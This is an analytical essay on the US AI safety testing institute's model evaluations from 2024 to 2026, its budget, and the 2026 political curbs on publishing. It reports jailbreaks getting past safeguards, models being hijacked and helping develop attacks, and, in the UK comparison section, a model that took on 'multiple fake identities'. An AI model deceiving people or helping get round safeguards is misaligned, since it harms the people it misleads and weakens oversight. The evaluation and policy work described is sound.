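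According to the full report on Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), staff first ran each test on practice tasks and checked the output for problems that had held the model back. They then adjusted the prompts and the software around the model, ran the full test and reviewed the results. In many tests the model worked as an agent. It received a goal and some tools, proposed an action, received the result from a sealed-off computer environment, and repeated this until it succeeded or ran out of steps.

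The tests covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. The table shows some of the US institute's results. A jailbreak is an input written to get around a model's safeguards.

| The US institute's test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on DNA and protein sequences | Slightly better than human experts when it had software tools | Well below the experts without the tools |
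| 40 hacking challenges from public competitions | Solved 32.5% | The best other model solved 35% |
| Improving machine-learning models, where 100% is the best human result | 57% | 48% for the best other model |
| Publicly available jailbreaks | Got past the safeguards in most cases | Earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other systems |

The hacking scores look more precise than they are. Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 challenges (32.5 per cent), one fewer than the best comparison model (35 per cent). The UK institute reported that Sonnet solved 36 per cent of its "apprentice" tasks, against 29 per cent for the best other model, but that was five tasks against four, out of only 14. Both institutes warned that small differences could fall within the margin of error. The safeguards result is much firmer, because a working jailbreak shows a weakness whatever the sample size.

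The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* presented the biology and safeguards results as alarming and as proof that the institute's work was important. The safeguards did fail, but the US institute had tried only jailbreaks that anyone could find, so the failure was stronger evidence about the model than about the institute's skill.

The US institute relied on public material in all four areas. The UK institute also used 32 hacking tasks, a set of software tests and some jailbreaks that it or its contractors had developed privately. Private tasks are better evidence, partly because their designers can base them on specific kinds of misuse, but they take specialists months to build. The US institute's smaller budget probably made the most difference to the quality of the work here.

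The institutes described their time with Sonnet as "a limited period of access". The US institute signed its agreement with Anthropic in August and the model came out on 22 October, so the institute probably had only weeks to test it. Both institutes wrote that more time, more resources and more experiments with agent design would have supported firmer conclusions. They also spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so the scores may understate what the model could do for a determined user.

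These caveats are weak evidence that the US institute in particular was underfunded, because its better-funded British partner signed the same ones. The developer's release schedule limited both institutes. They also warned readers not to take the results as a sign that the model was safe to release.

For o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported on three of the same areas and left out safeguards. OpenAI had supplied an early version that lacked some of the protections planned for release. This version also had trouble using tools, so the evaluators had to rewrite their own software to help it recover from errors. The model solved 18 of the US institute's 40 hacking challenges (45 per cent), while the best comparison model solved 14. It scored 79 per cent on the UK institute's easiest hacking tasks, below the best comparison model's 90 per cent.

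Specialists from the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA joined the institute's experts in reading records of o1's attempts at the challenges. They gave opinions on how realistic the challenges were and what the model might be able to do in real attacks. A small office can therefore get some of the expertise it lacks from other agencies, at least for as long as a transcript review takes.

### Chinese models, 2025 and 2026

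After Lutnick told the institute to compare American and adversary systems, its main public evaluations were of Chinese models. Most of these models are open-weight, so the institute could test them without the developers' consent.

The first large evaluation came out in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* concluded that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. The institute compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. It found the DeepSeek models far easier to jailbreak or hijack, and four times as likely to repeat inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives. Two months later CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and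 judged it the most capable Chinese model when it was released.

The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring of 2026 was more ambitious. CAISI (2026) estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. To get a single measure from many tests, the institute adapted a method from exam scoring called item response theory. It assumes that each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and that the chance of success is

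p = σ(θ − δ)

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of solving it. The institute fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to hacking, software, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then converted each model's ability into a score.

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each plus or minus 28 points. On this scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5, which led by 460, had about 14 times DeepSeek's odds.

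DeepSeek's own results had put its model level with American models that were only two months old. The institute's finding differed mainly because it included tests that DeepSeek had not reported. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 per cent on the institute's private software test and 32 per cent on its hacking test, while GPT-5.5 scored 78 and 71 per cent. The two models were within three points of each other in each of three mathematics competitions. The size of the lag therefore depends heavily on which tests go into the average.

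A sceptic could argue that a government office under orders to compare American and Chinese AI has a motive to choose tests that favour the American side. To guard against this, the institute chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. But tests chosen in advance can still favour one side, and outsiders cannot inspect the private benchmarks. DeepSeek's hacking score was also an estimate based on a subset of the tasks.

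The best evidence of the institute's fairness is that it published a result that did not suit the administration. In 2025 it had found DeepSeek's models more expensive to use than American ones, but in 2026 it reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than the most competitive American model on five of seven benchmarks.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) concluded that the Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. Overall, it matched an American model released six months earlier, and in hacking, one released four months earlier. In August, Khanna wrote that Chinese models might be only three to six months behind, a smaller gap than CAISI estimated in May but close to its July results.

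The institute again disagreed with the developer. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but the model scored 42 per cent on the institute's private software test, well below the 60 per cent the older Opus 4.6 scored in May. GLM-5.2 also refused most openly malicious requests for help with hacking, but it never refused any of ten longer tasks that required developing a working attack from a known flaw.

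The same assessment shows that the institute had good access to American models, because it includes scores for a preview version of Anthropic's Mythos with the outer layer of safeguards switched off. Mythos scored 57 per cent on the test of developing attacks, compared with 21 per cent for GLM-5.2.

Later in July the institute and its UK counterpart tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and published their results seven days after the model's release. One test in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. On a separate set of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best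 American models did about 20 times.

Working quickly limited the evaluation. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes could run only some of their hacking tests, and their overall estimate rested on one benchmark. They scored GLM-5.2 at 24 per cent on that benchmark, though the US institute had scored it at 21 per cent earlier in the month. Differences of a few points between models should therefore carry little weight.

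The institute's methods improved a great deal between 2024 and 2026. By the summer of 2026 it had built its own private tests of software skill, resistance to hijacking, and safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. It did this with a nearly flat budget and long gaps between directors, so its competence and the continuity of its methods did not depend on money or leadership alone.

Almost all of the institute's published tests run on a computer. In 2024 the institute suggested that experiments with people doing practical biology in a laboratory would better show how much a model helps. Such experiments need participants, supervisors and laboratory space, and an office with $10 million a year would struggle to pay for many of them.

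### Flaws reported to developers

Finding a security flaw and telling the developer is useful even if the public hears about it later or not at all. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both credited the institute with helping them fix flaws in their systems. A year later, however, Transformer noted that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the American one.

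This suggests that the UK institute had become better at the work or had more people doing it. It isn't conclusive, because developers choose what to put in these documents and the US institute may have reported flaws privately. British red-teamers seem to work quickly. The Star reported that they got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours.

### The order to stop publishing

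In May 2026 the institute seemed to be gaining influence. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the institute's three new testing agreements as a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. Transformer reported that the Commerce Department removed the details of the agreements from its website later that month without explanation.

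Trump's executive order of 2 June gave a large part of the testing to other agencies. The Treasury secretary and the heads of the NSA and CISA were to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of advanced models, according to the Office of Senator Budd (2026). They were also to decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", and the NSA's director could decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

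There was a practical case for this, since the NSA has more hacking specialists than the institute and is already equipped for classified work. But some officials thought the order gave a new group work the institute was already doing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June. The Journal's unnamed sources also said administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told the institute to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order. The institute could keep testing and share its findings with other agencies.

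Officials were reportedly worried that people could use advanced models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Secrecy makes sense for a working attack method or a recipe that a model produced, but less so for an overall score or a statement that a model's safeguards failed. The institute had published such scores and statements before without giving attackers instructions.

In the same week, the administration used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's most advanced models, and the institute had little influence on the decision. Transformer reported that the institute's director, Chris Fall, was briefed on the model's capabilities, and that his staff seem to have tested it days before it went offline. But the outcome depended on a contest among Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and others close to the president. The Brennan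 Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued that weakened agencies, contradictory aims and openness to outside interests had undermined trust in the administration's oversight of AI. In this case at least, the institute had the skill and access to test the model, but decision-makers apparently gave its results little weight.

The pause on publishing was only partial. The institute released its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, a month after the reported instruction. The GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July but quotes Z.ai's market value on 17 July, so the institute must have finished it on or after 17 July. Both reports assessed Chinese models and included American ones for comparison. Officials may have lifted the pause for foreign models or meant it only for American ones. ABC News wrote in November that the institute had stopped publishing its research, which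 fits the months after July better than it fits June and July.

Even before June, the institute's public reports covered only a handful of its more than 40 evaluations. Many of the others probably went unpublished because of confidentiality towards developers. The pause further limited this public record, which was already sparse, especially on American models.

### Questions from Congress

The first objection came from Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, who on 26 June asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let the institute publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that the institute's reports on DeepSeek had warned businesses against using unsafe models. He supported the NSA's new role but wanted it to work with the institute.

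In early August, Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand of New York wrote to the White House to ask how the administration was assessing frontier models, according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026). They called for a public framework with a basis in law and requested an unclassified answer within 30 days (U.S. Senate, 2026).

Later that month, Khanna complained that the institute had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2026). The July reports support his complaint, since they cover abilities, security and safeguards but not political content. A lack of money is unlikely to explain the omission, because the institute had run such tests in 2025 and could have reused many of the questions.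 The omission is also politically odd, because the AI Action Plan had asked for this kind of test.

The administration kept its testing rules secret. It finalised the voluntary framework for frontier models in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Democrats were still asking for it in October (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). In September the administration reached an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for the records, but by early November it was declining to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders could not tell what the institute tested under the framework, or what happened when a model did badly.

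### Closer to the White House

The plan to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House became public on 12 October. The Information, as summarised by Reuters, reported that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the institute six months earlier. The White House's involvement would therefore have begun in about April, before the order to stop publishing. The informal reporting that ABC News described in November was therefore probably a further step in an existing arrangement. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the institute's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions on AI.

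Critics feared the White House would politicise the institute's work or soften its findings. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told ABC News she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would carry out AI policy for the public's benefit. No one has documented the White House altering a result. But the June instruction shows that officials there could decide whether the public saw a result, so an outsider reading a favourable report can no longer rule out that an unpublished, unfavourable one exists.

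Others hoped that the move would bring prominence and money. The hope for prominence is plausible. In June the institute had tested an important model, but people with better access to the president then settled the matter. If the institute's officials had taken part in that decision, the test results might have counted for more.

The claim about money is weaker. The administration had already asked Congress for $27 million before the move, and the request stalled in Congress. Closer ties with the administration might make it push harder for the increase, but they could also make some members of Congress more reluctant to fund an office whose findings they can't see.

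### What the UK institute published

The UK institute is a useful comparison because it tested many of the same models in the same months. Besides its quick report on Mythos, it found in spring 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI models could complete the simulated 32-step network attack much faster than a skilled human. Although the institute needs Anthropic's cooperation, by early September it had published the unwelcome finding that one of the company's models had taken on "multiple fake identities" (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*).

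The UK institute kept publishing reports about American frontier models in the months when the US institute had reportedly been told to stop. But it is not fully open either. It shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies, and it withheld its biology results from the 2024 report on Sonnet. It also doesn't receive information about how developers train their models.

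Its larger budget explains some of this. More staff can run and write up more tests, and The Star described partnerships with national security agencies that a small office would struggle to maintain. But the US institute published a detailed report on DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, and its budget was the same in June.

### Too small to be credible?

The institute's small size is a stronger reason to doubt its coverage of every serious danger than to doubt any single test, because running one test well takes fewer specialists. IFP thought that even its $26 million version of the institute could run core tests on new American and foreign models for weapons risks, hacking, propaganda and hidden backdoors, though less often and less thoroughly than the $84 million version. With less than half of that $26 million, the institute has to leave out some dangers or test for them less thoroughly.

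The institute also has only 15 to 24 employees, but that number understates the effort behind some of its results. The NSA and CISA helped interpret the o1 tests, the UK institute shared the work on three of the models, and Scale AI built a chemistry test at its own expense. However, the institute can't count on this help whenever a new model arrives.

The conclusion drawn from these two claims, that the institute's tests miss things, is certainly true. Both institutes wrote in 2024 that users would probably find ways to get more out of the models and to bypass their safeguards. A larger institute would miss less, but it would still have limited time before each release.

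Test results can be credible even when the tests miss some problems. Evaluators who get past a model's safeguards have shown that it can be done, regardless of the size of their team. When they fail, how much the result reveals depends on how thoroughly they searched. A small budget therefore weakens the institute's reassurances much more than its warnings. Comparisons between models fall somewhere in between, because a limited effort can still be fair if each model gets the same time, tools and number of attempts.

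Only a narrower version of the argument is sound. If the institute declared a model safe, that declaration would be weak evidence. The institute was careful not to make one in 2024. The risk of false reassurance is greater now, because the government may rely on tests that outsiders can't see to decide whether a model is safe to release.

### Access and political control

The institute's record partly supports a more hopeful view, that a small team can find what matters if it has good access. Because the institute could use versions of Mythos and other leading models with fewer safeguards, it could measure how far Chinese models lagged behind. It assessed Kimi K3 within a week with British help. It also found a large gap between DeepSeek's published results and its performance on unfamiliar tests.

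These successes were mostly in hacking and software, where computers can score the answers and a few engineers can run thousands of attempts. The view is less convincing for biological weapons, which also require laboratory experiments. It also assumes that the small team can follow every important release, which becomes harder as more developers reach the frontier. The developers' lists of vulnerabilities don't mention the institute, which suggests that good access may not be enough.

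A third view is that political control damaged the institute's credibility more than lack of money did. The timing supports this view, because the institute's budget, legal standing and agreements with developers hardly changed between May and June 2026, but it went from publishing its findings to needing permission to publish them. Officials would have given the same instruction to an institute with $84 million. That institute might have had more allies to object, and a statute might have given Congress firmer grounds to complain, but neither would have guaranteed publication.

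Lack of money had hurt the institute's credibility more gradually, by limiting the tests it could build and the dangers it could cover. The effect was greatest on its competence, and the 2024 reports clearly show the gap with Britain. White House decisions mattered much more than money for its independence and published results, the main subjects of dispute in 2026. If the restrictions remain, the extra reports that NIST promised Congress in its FY2027 request may be available only to the government.
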